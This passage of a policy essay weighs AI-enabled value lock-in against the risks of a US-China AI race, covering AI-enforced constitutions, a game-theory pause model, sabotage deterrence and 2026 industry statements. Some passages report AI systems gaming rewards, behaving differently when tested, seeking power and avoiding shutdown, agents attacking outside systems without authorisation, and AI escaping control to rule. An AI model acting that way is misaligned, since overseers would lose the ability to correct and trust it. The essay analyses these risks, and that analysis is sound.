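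Keeping several copies protects the stored mind from accidents. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error in any given digit, the institution can keep three copies and accept the value found in most of them, which lowers the error rate to about 0.03 percent. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001 percent. This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. An earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread them around the world.

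Even a perfect copy of an AI that enforces a constitution has to keep learning about a changing world. If its values are mixed up with its other habits of thought, as people's seem to be, what it learns might change them. To limit this, the institution could frequently reset most of its AIs to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise the ones that had learned a lot. For the hardest questions, it could start several fresh copies of the original and give each the evidence in a different order. If the order changed their verdicts, the institution would know that something irrelevant was influencing them.

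These precautions partly answer Hanson's objection that software decays as people alter it, since the institution can always go back to the unaltered version. They don't settle how the institution should handle an argument that keeps changing its judges' minds. It might accept the argument as a discovery, train simple AIs to recognise it and keep everyone else away from it, or stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that either of the last two responses could indefinitely preserve values that would prove incoherent on reflection.

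They also describe a possibility that would count against premise 4. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers eventually reach, institutions that kept reflecting might end up with similar values, whatever they started with. A hegemon that allowed inquiry could then correct itself without rivals, and only one that refused to inquire could keep bad values permanently.

### Enforcement without people

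80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical causes of collapse in totalitarian states. Resistance often succeeds because officials or soldiers stop obeying. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within days. A government whose soldiers were loyal AIs would not face such a refusal.

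Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme version in which one AI watches each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that could probably do as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times world output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, it would fall a thousandfold in 12 to 39 years, which would bring the cost of watching everyone below 1 percent of world output.

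They doubt that a dominant institution would need so much surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping into space. It might not need to censor anyone, because people who neither staffed nor supplied the government could do it little harm by changing their minds. Open moral debate could therefore continue without affecting the law.

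The founders could also let voters change the law, in which case the AI would protect the voting procedure and not any particular result. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. If the founders allowed for it, moral change could continue as long as the constitution lasted.

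The argument concerns what is feasible, not what is likely, and it depends on strong assumptions. AGI must be able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. The institution must already have uncontested military and economic dominance and want to keep it. Its builders must also have solved the alignment problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, which nobody has yet done.

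Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an easier version of alignment would be enough. The AIs need only match human abilities, and a dominant institution could ban competing systems and take as long as it liked to test its own. But a power has to win the race before it can take its time. If it won with AIs it had built in a hurry, it would depend on those AIs while it designed more reliable ones.

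They call their arguments about storing values and defending a dominant institution solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. Even on defence, they worry that one cyberattack might damage a centralised system worldwide, which it could not do to a divided one.

### Lasting long enough to last forever

MacAskill adds other ways for rulers to keep control, such as avoiding death. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind into a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies. Stalin might not have been safe among them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that copies of a human mind could come into conflict, since each would care about its own happiness. Stalin's copies would presumably also share his suspicion of colleagues.

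A second way is to choose the values of the next generation. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely approved of him would not need to spy on them. Even a free society might make sure its children agreed with it, and would then lose a source of moral change that does not depend on foreign rivals. White Americans' support for integrated schools, for instance, rose partly because younger people replaced older ones.

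People may also become able to make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who makes himself so certain that his faith is true that no evidence could rationally change his mind. Ordinary people might do the same under social pressure, to prove that they would never adopt a hated opinion.

Finally, rulers may no longer face surprises from new technology. Printing helped Protestantism spread, and farming favoured societies that accepted hierarchy. If scientists eventually discovered everything important, a state MacAskill calls technological maturity, no such upheavals would remain. AI advisers would also help rulers avoid the mistakes that brought down earlier governments.

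A regime doesn't need all these methods at the start, because lock-in can be gradual. MacAskill calls the point at which each secure period leads to a longer one "lock-in escape velocity". If rₙ is the chance of losing power in period n, the chance of never losing it is

S = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

Suppose the risk is 20 percent in the first period and halves in each later one. Then the chance of survival is S = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which comes to about 0.65. If the risk stays at 20 percent, the chance of survival falls towards zero. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which the risk is 20 percent divided by the period number, so it is 10 percent in the second period and 5 percent in the fourth.

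| Periods survived | Risk stays at 20 percent | Risk falls as 20 percent divided by the period number | Risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 61% | 66% |
| 10 | 11% | 54% | 65% |
| 20 | 1% | 47% | 65% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 22% | 65% |
| All | 0 | 0 | 65% |

The regime has a chance of lasting forever only if the risks in all periods add up to a finite total. In the halving case they add up to 40 percent. In the intermediate case the total grows without limit, so the regime is certain to fall eventually, but it still has a 22 percent chance of surviving a thousand periods, which would be ten thousand years if each period were ten years. The certainty of its eventual fall would therefore matter little to people living under it.

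The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that risk keeps halving. If some danger kept the risk at 1 percent per period, the regime would eventually fall, on average a hundred periods later. Rulers might also make themselves less safe over time, for example by surrounding themselves with people who never tell them bad news.

### An institution that has never existed

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib object that this literature pays too little attention to how institutions behave. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument requires what they call a "dominant institution", with uncontested military and economic power. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that even the United States did not qualify when it alone had atomic weapons. They conclude that lock-in depends less on what AI can do than on whether a dominant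 institution could arise.

Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for a constitution enforced by AI to arise if AGI appears in liberal democracies, where elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist to stop any group from gaining permanent control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine most of the world's powers agreeing to set up an AI institution and arm it, perhaps because AI could guarantee a compromise between groups with different values. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the groups in a divided society would consent. They can already bind themselves with contracts and laws of varying strength, and may not want a promise that nobody can revise.

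Their objection works well against dominance by consent but less well against dominance by victory. A separation of powers stops a president from overruling the courts, but it doesn't stop the country from becoming far stronger than its neighbours. Britain had a parliament, independent judges and contested elections in 1850, when it used its navy to coerce Brazil. If MacAskill is right that AI could turn a small lead into a decisive one, a liberal state could become dominant abroad while its institutions at home worked as designed. The lack of a precedent is also only limited reassurance, because no country has ever had AGI.

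Goldstein and Salib add that lock-in may not matter much for choosing the best institutions. Markets can satisfy people's preferences even if the people are selfish, so a society might do well without further moral progress. They concede that lock-in is more worrying on theories that measure welfare by something else, such as pleasure or friendship. But even if preferences are the right measure, somebody has to decide whose preferences count. Atlantic slave markets served the preferences of buyers and sellers but treated enslaved people as goods, and it took a moral change before those people could take part in markets themselves.

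### What it costs to avoid an argument

MacAskill worries that people who like their present values might choose not to learn a moral truth, even if they would act on it once they learned it. Goldstein and Salib answer that this refusal works in the long run only if it brings no competitive disadvantage. A visionary who retreats to the desert to keep his views pure may die there without passing them on. An evangelist who preaches to everybody spreads his views, but any conversation may convince him that he is wrong. Goldstein and Salib argue that moral progress should win in the end if open discussion favours true ideas over merely catchy ones.

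Caplan describes a similar tradeoff for totalitarian states. The Soviet Union could isolate its future leaders and fall behind, or educate them about the West and risk their loyalty. The historian Stephen Kotkin says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that competition threatens the survival of an autocratic regime every day, whereas France could fall behind in AI without endangering its political system. If he is right, autocrats would gain the most from a world without rivals.

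Goldstein and Salib do not apply their argument to a hegemon, but it seems to fail there. The visionary dies because he needs things that other people have, and a hegemon already has them. A hegemon that refused to hear an argument might miss useful knowledge and grow more slowly, but nobody else would be growing faster, so the loss would not endanger its rule. It could also choose what to suppress, as Qin's officials did when they burned books. AIs that read everything first could separate useful knowledge from unwelcome moral argument much more precisely than those officials could.

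Groups living under the hegemon would still be at a disadvantage if they closed themselves off. A church that forbade its members to talk to outsiders, for example, would probably lose ground to a more open one, as long as the government let people leave. So Goldstein and Salib's argument gives some reason to expect moral progress among the hegemon's subjects, but much less to expect it from the hegemon itself.

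### Parties, courts and movements

If subjects can still argue and organise, they might change the hegemon without help from abroad. British abolitionists did much of their work by arguing and organising at home. Internal rivals could most plausibly replace foreign ones under a liberal hegemon whose AIs enforce a constitution that guarantees free elections and independent courts.

Elections would help a good deal, and they don't need a foreign enemy to work. Goldstein and Salib argue that democracies correct mistakes even when voters know little about policy, because voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the government. Losing parties accept defeat because they expect other chances to win. Goldstein and Salib think these benefits will be more valuable in the far future, when uncertainty is greater and bad policies are easier to entrench.

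But voters judge how things are going partly by looking at other countries, as Hume's contemporaries looked at the tolerant Dutch. Citizens of a world hegemon could compare the present with the past and one region with another. Comparing regions would help only if they could differ on important matters.

Elections also do least for people who can't vote. Dissenters used their votes on behalf of enslaved people in the Caribbean, who had none, but they took half a century to win abolition of the slave trade and then of slavery. Most Black Southerners could not vote in 1954 either, and embarrassment abroad gave the federal government another reason to take their side. Under a national hegemon, everyone outside the winning country would have no vote in the government that mattered most, and no rival power would compete for their support.

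AI could also make votes easy to manufacture. Goldstein and Salib point out that if each AI had one vote, AI voters could soon outnumber people. Anyone could create large numbers of AIs that agreed with them, so whoever bought the most computing power would win.

Courts might become less useful if AI made them more faithful to the founders. MacAskill compares reloading an original AGI to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution meant. Madison owned about a hundred slaves. The Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment, on which *Brown v. Board of Education* rests, also paid for segregated schools in Washington. Scholars still disagree about what its members would have said about school segregation. That uncertainty gave the justices of 1954 room to decide for themselves, and they would have had less room if they could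 have questioned those members. The founders of an AI-enforced constitution could avoid this by telling the AGI to follow later generations' understanding of broad words such as "equal", but they would have to think of it in advance.

Protest movements usually need leverage, such as the Norwegian workers' power to stop production. Goldstein and Salib give several reasons a government might still need its people after AI has replaced most workers. If citizens owned the AIs that produced the country's wealth, the government would depend on those citizens for taxes, and they could threaten to shut down production. New technology might put powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach, which would give rulers more to fear. AIs might also have goals of their own, so rulers would have to bargain with them.

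These replies are weakest against the institution in the thought experiment. A government with perfectly loyal AI police could seize the machines of owners who refused to pay, and it would watch for dangerous weapons before anything else. AIs with goals of their own would restrain it, but only because its builders had failed to align them. The point about ownership is more persuasive before any government has such a force, when citizens who own a large share of the AIs might be able to prevent a government from getting it.

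Political competition within a hegemon could therefore replace foreign rivals for most purposes, if the hegemon kept its elections open, let its regions differ and still depended on its citizens. It would work poorly for people who were ruled without a vote. If the hegemon's police needed nobody's consent and its constitution could not be amended, parties and movements could survive without changing anything important.

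### Which state wins

Because so much depends on the constitution, it would matter who wins. MacAskill points out that many people who think nobody can predict the far future still believe that a world run by rebellious AIs would be worse than one run by humans. He sees no strong reason why they could judge that but not whether American hegemony would be better or worse than Chinese hegemony. He doesn't say which he prefers, but he suggests that America's founders may have influenced the very distant future, since liberal values have lasted in the United States for 250 years and could end up in AI-enforced institutions if the country wins.

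A winner with contested elections and an independent press would start with more ways to correct itself than a one-party state would. That is a reason to prefer the United States to China, but a weaker one than it may seem, because American institutions can change before the race ends, as Nord and colleagues' figures for 2025 suggest. A government that kept its discoveries from spreading abroad might also have needed tight control over its own companies and scientists. The constitution that matters is the one in force when the winner gains a decisive advantage, which might differ greatly from the one in force when the race began.

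The number of people in charge may matter more than which country they come from. MacAskill thinks people who become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator from a democratic country might be as dangerous as one from anywhere else. Emergencies could help a dictator, because the surveillance that stops someone from making a biological weapon can also be used to find political opponents.

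### Several powers and no change

This could happen even if rival powers remained. A country that had not won the race could still use loyal AIs to lock in its own constitution. If no other country could invade it, its values might last as long as a hegemon's would.

Orwell feared something similar before he wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a 1944 letter quoted in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *You Do Not Exist* (2024), he imagined a world of "two or three great superstates which are unable to conquer one another". Orwell wrote that Hitler could not decree that two and two make five, because his gunners needed them to make four, but that a leader in a world without conquest could. On this view, the danger of defeat keeps leaders from imposing falsehoods, so a rival who can't defeat them does little to restrain them.

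The novel's superstates are still at war, and an essay from the Mises Institute argues that this permanent cold war is what allows their rulers to impose totalitarianism. A distant enemy gives a government an excuse for repression without a real risk of losing. Caplan argues in an Econlib post about the novel that if Luxembourg were much poorer than its neighbours, its people would notice and its government would be in danger, but people in a country as vast as Orwell's Oceania rarely remember that others exist. Although a novel is not evidence that such a world would be stable, this one shows that counting the powers is not enough, because a few very large, closed ones might influence each other less than many small, open ones do.

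In the past, strong defences such as castles and trenches worked only until attackers found a way through them. MacAskill thinks that advanced technology could make the defender's advantage permanent, most plausibly in space, where distances might protect whole star systems from attack. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take no more energy than the sun gives off in minutes or hours. Whoever settled a system first might keep it. Trade could later move resources between owners, as Goldstein and Salib expect, but owners can trade without changing their values.

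Treaties could have the same effect on earth. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AIs to obey a shared treaty, once each had a reliable way to inspect the other's systems. Entrants in the 2015 programming contest hid cheats in inspection software, which shows how hard that inspection might be. Both countries would have good reasons to try, since they could settle their disputes without going to war. Such a treaty might last indefinitely and bind people who later want something different.

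How much moral pressure survived would depend on the treaty's terms. The Peace of Augsburg gave dissenting subjects the right to leave, and an AI-enforced treaty with a similar clause would end conquest but still let people leave and see how a different society lives. The American constitution of 1787, by contrast, required free states to return enslaved people who had escaped. If AI-run powers agreed to return everyone who fled and to block each other's broadcasts, each could keep its values unchanged for as long as the agreement held.

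## The AI race of 2025 and 2026

Premise 5, that a world of several AI powers is no worse than a world under one, depends on how much harm those powers would do while they competed. The United States and China lead in AI, and what they and their companies did in 2025 and 2026 is the best evidence so far of how much harm their continued rivalry would do.

### Three dangers

Rendall and colleagues argue that if a country races to superintelligence, a rival may overtake it, the competition may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI.

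The simplest risk of starting a race is being overtaken. At most one country can win, and a country that starts a race because it is ahead may not stay ahead. If China is not racing now, an American attempt to win might persuade it to start. People who want to preserve rivalry have another reason to worry, because the winner might then have no equal.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It speeds up the automation of fighting, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Several governments have promised that people will stay in charge of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep that promise. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision, and a weaker state losing ground might want something similar. An AI system short of superintelligence could miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an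 enemy might trick it.

AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are often wrong. Two rival governments could therefore each believe they would win a war. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon might also prefer to fight while it could still win. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a war to begin, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

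Rendall and colleagues don't think preventive war is certain, or even easy to imagine. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research would be extraordinarily risky. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government would be most tempted to attack if it saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

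The risk of losing control comes from how developers train AI. They use rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Rewarding a system's behaviour also reveals little about the reasons for it. Many advanced systems can tell when somebody is testing them and sometimes behave differently, so good test results may not predict what they do afterwards. More power and resources would help a superintelligent system achieve almost any goal, and a shutdown would prevent it from doing so.

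Racing makes this worse, because a powerful system takes less time to build than one that is also safe. Competitors have less time for safety research, move people and money away from it, keep secrets, and find it harder to work with rival researchers. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. If nine out of ten developers judge a system too dangerous to release and the tenth disagrees, the tenth will still release it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

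Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would appear by 2043. These are informed guesses. Rose Hadshar concluded in a review the same year that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

### Whether China is racing

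Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are already in a race to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In public, at least, the Chinese government does not talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation. Even the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

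This evidence is stronger on American exaggeration than on China's intentions, since a government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons might not announce it. Chinese companies are ambitious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. American officials could easily mistake a company's plan like this for a national strategy.

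American intentions are easier to document. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Chinese leaders take such statements seriously, they may start racing because they fear what the other side would do if it won, which is also why many Americans want to race.

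### When a pause serves both sides

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that no great power would keep to one. They argue that the United States would do better to carry on whether or not China paused. Roussel and colleagues, mostly philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, use game theory to examine when this is true. Their preprint has not yet gone through peer review.

In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and if it wins, its AI is certain to be safe. A state that races and wins has an 85 percent chance of a safe result and a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. The payoffs depend on four quantities.

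- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, with zero meaning that the states are equal.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser does just as well.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe victory, which is worth 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, small differences in capability or speed almost decide who wins.

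If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races against one that pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If p is a state's chance of winning, s₁ its own level of safety and s₂ its rival's, its expected payoff is

U = p[s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (1 − p)[s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

Suppose the two states are equal, the winner takes everything, σ is 0.1, and each state thinks losing control would be three times as bad as a safe victory would be good. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. But racing lowers the value of winning from 1 to 0.85 − (0.15 × 3), which is 0.40. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.82 × 0.40, or about 0.33. The other payoffs are calculated with the same formula.

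| This state's choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| Race | 0.327 | −0.025 |

Here, both states would much rather pause together than race together, and neither would gain by breaking a joint pause. But a state that expects its rival to race does best to race too. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of trust, because the outcome depends on whether each side believes the other.

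The critics are right if governments worry less about losing control. With C at 1, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. Racing is also the better choice if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.28 each, although they would have got 0.50 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each make the best choice for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

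The thresholds between these situations depend heavily on W and σ. For two equal states, the formulas give the following values of C.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cost above which neither gains by breaking a joint pause | Cost above which a state should pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A clear lead can make a pause harder to keep. Suppose C is still 3 and W is 1, but one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice. The leader now does better by pausing, whatever the follower does. But the follower gains by racing while the leader pauses, because its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. It would keep to a joint pause only if it put C, the harm from losing control, above about 3.6. American policies meant to widen the gap with China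 could therefore give China a stronger reason to cheat on an agreement.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that pausing removes all risk, and it takes the 15 percent figure from surveys of researchers. Each state in the model chooses once, whereas real governments could watch each other and change course. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single decision-maker, though they point out that an American president's party must consider the next election. They describe σ partly as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula has no outcome in which nobody builds it.

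Even if both states pause, one still wins, and if W is 1 the winner takes everything. Such a moratorium would save humanity from uncontrolled AI but leave one power in charge. The rivalry that drives moral change would survive only if W were low enough for the loser to keep its independence and some influence. A low W also makes a joint pause easier to keep, so anyone who wants both safety and rivalry has two reasons to look for ways to make losing less terrible.

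Roussel and colleagues argue that C, the perceived cost of losing control, is rising. They cite a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The value of C that matters is the one held by the few people who decide, and it may move differently from the public's.

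### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody can yet verify compliance. They also reject an American project to build superintelligence first, because satellites would spot its computing centre and China would not wait to see whether the United States gained control of the world or lost control of its AI.

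They propose that rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name copies the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. They would start with the mildest methods:

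1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training process, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Cyberattacks openly disable the cooling or power supply of data centres.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. The attackers threaten or strike targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, whether or not governments recognise it. Data centres above ground can't be protected from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make clear how they would respond to a threatening project, put data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish such a project from ordinary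 commercial services. AI systems might carry out these inspections and protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it was following the rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their wider plan a "Multipolar Strategy", and it suits the case for rivalry better than most proposals do. If it worked, no state could gain a decisive advantage, and no state would need to trust another's good intentions. They also have a strong reason to want the race to stop. They fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, much as some people said during the Cold War that they would rather be dead than Red. They contrast this with the first atomic test. Some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The 15 percent in Roussel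 and colleagues' model is 50,000 times that limit.

The plan depends on sabotage remaining easy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. AI could make projects this resistant by improving its owners' computer security. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine a government bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country.

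Timing is another difficulty. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack, which everyone would notice, but MAIM requires a government to act before anything has happened, on its own judgement that a project has become too dangerous. An AI project might look much the same from outside a month before an intelligence explosion as it did the year before. A government that waited for clear evidence might be too late, while acting on weak evidence might start a war over an ordinary commercial system. Inspections would help, but a state that agreed to thorough inspections would already have accepted much of what a moratorium needs.

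Constant fear of sabotage could also weaken the rivalry that MAIM is meant to preserve. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and they advise against driving these researchers out in search of perfect security. A frightened government might do it anyway. The United States and China would then still have their armies but would lose some of the human contact through which rivals learn from each other.

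### What companies and governments did in 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The employees said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

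The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow AI development later, but they did not ask anyone to pause. The Decoder noted that they did not all agree with each other. Axios' headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described the companies' position in game-theory terms. If the companies really are in a prisoner's dilemma, better monitoring will not be enough, because each would still gain by racing. Monitoring would help much more if all the companies were willing to slow down and only their doubts about each other stopped them. Around the same time, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare for what AI could do.

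State legislators wanted the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. In a 4 September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Eight days later Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the two leading American developers. He gave two reasons: AI was starting to help build its own successors, and AI agents had attacked outside computer systems without authorisation several times that year. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the three steps he proposed. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would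 then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones where they could, although compliance would be hard to verify.

To stop China from catching up, Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of the country and prevent Chinese companies from stealing or imitating American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But the average American lead since 2023 has been about seven months. The United States could not spend a year or two on safety and remain ahead unless China slowed down too or the export controls worked very well.

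His competitors quickly agreed in general terms. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that the companies were still raising money to build more capable systems. Anthropic itself was preparing to sell shares to the public.

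The two governments were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. The *Global Times* had some grounds for this, since Amodei's plan would restrict China's chips before any agreement with China. The rejections suggest that in September neither government considered losing control as serious a danger as the companies did, or that neither trusted the other enough to act on it.

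After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Reuters reported in late September that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November. The American side also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, similar to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, so it is more relevant to the risk of war than to the pace of AI development.

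On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor can check only whether a company follows its own rules, so even an honest audit will not slow down a company whose rules allow it to race.

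In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them. Amodei argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and, if necessary, withhold their systems. This is a useful correction to any calculation that treats 15 percent as fixed. It is also a reason to worry about competition, which affects all of those choices.

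These events show that competitors can recognise a shared danger while still racing. But by the end of November the main results were promises, audits and talks, and neither country had accepted a binding limit on how fast it could advance.

### What a race could end

Extinction would end moral change, because nobody would be left to notice an injustice or learn from a neighbour. Anyone who opposes a hegemon to protect future moral correction therefore has just as much reason to fear an AI race that kills everyone.

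Permanent loss of control would be nearly as final. Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI that escaped human control might come to rule. It would then be a singleton, perhaps with goals no human would have chosen. People might survive and go on arguing about right and wrong, but their arguments would have no effect unless the AI allowed it. Rendall and colleagues add that even an AI that recognised moral truths might not act on them.

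People could also lose control gradually, without any machine seizing power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies that hand one decision after another to AI because competitors that do so are faster, and armies that do the same to avoid losing. Each step looks sensible, but eventually nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy. Competition would then have produced a future that almost nobody wanted, as it did when farming spread. This process requires several rivals.

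A race can also produce the hegemon that supporters of rivalry want to avoid. If a lead in AI turns out to be decisive, a race will probably leave one power dominant, and the competitors will have restrained each other only until then. If a lead is not decisive, several powers will survive, but winning will be worth much less and the risks of rushing will be harder to justify.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a race ends in extinction or permanent loss of control. If it does not, let u be the chance that one power wins anyway. Let q be the chance that a single power would permanently stop moral correction. Correction then survives the race with probability (1 − p)(1 − uq), and it survives under a careful monopoly that nobody raced for with probability 1 − q. The race gives correction the better chance only if

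q > p / (1 − (1 − p)u)

With p at 15 percent, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, the result depends mostly on u.

| Chance that the race produces a single winner anyway (u) | How likely a single power must be to stop correction before the race is the better bet |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 15% |
| 50% | more than 26% |
| 90% | more than 64% |
| 100% | the race is never better |

The inputs are illustrative. The comparison favors monopoly by assuming that a careful one carries no risk of catastrophe. It favors the race by assuming that surviving rivals always keep correction going, and by counting extinction as no worse than frozen values, when extinction would also kill everyone alive. Even so, the last rows of the table show that defending a race because it preserves rivals works only if the race is unlikely to have a winner.

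### The case for winning first

Some people accept all these dangers and conclude that the United States should hurry. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if the country had a healthy lead, it could give up part of it to make its AI safe, and then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. On this view, a country that slows down leaves the most dangerous decisions to someone less scrupulous.

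The argument is strong if the rival is certain to race. In the payoffs above, a state that pauses alone gets −0.185, compared with −0.025 if it races too. But a joint pause gives it 0.500, so a government that wrongly assumed its rival was racing would give up most of what it could have gained. So it matters a great deal whether China is racing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts about the American story deserve more attention than they get.

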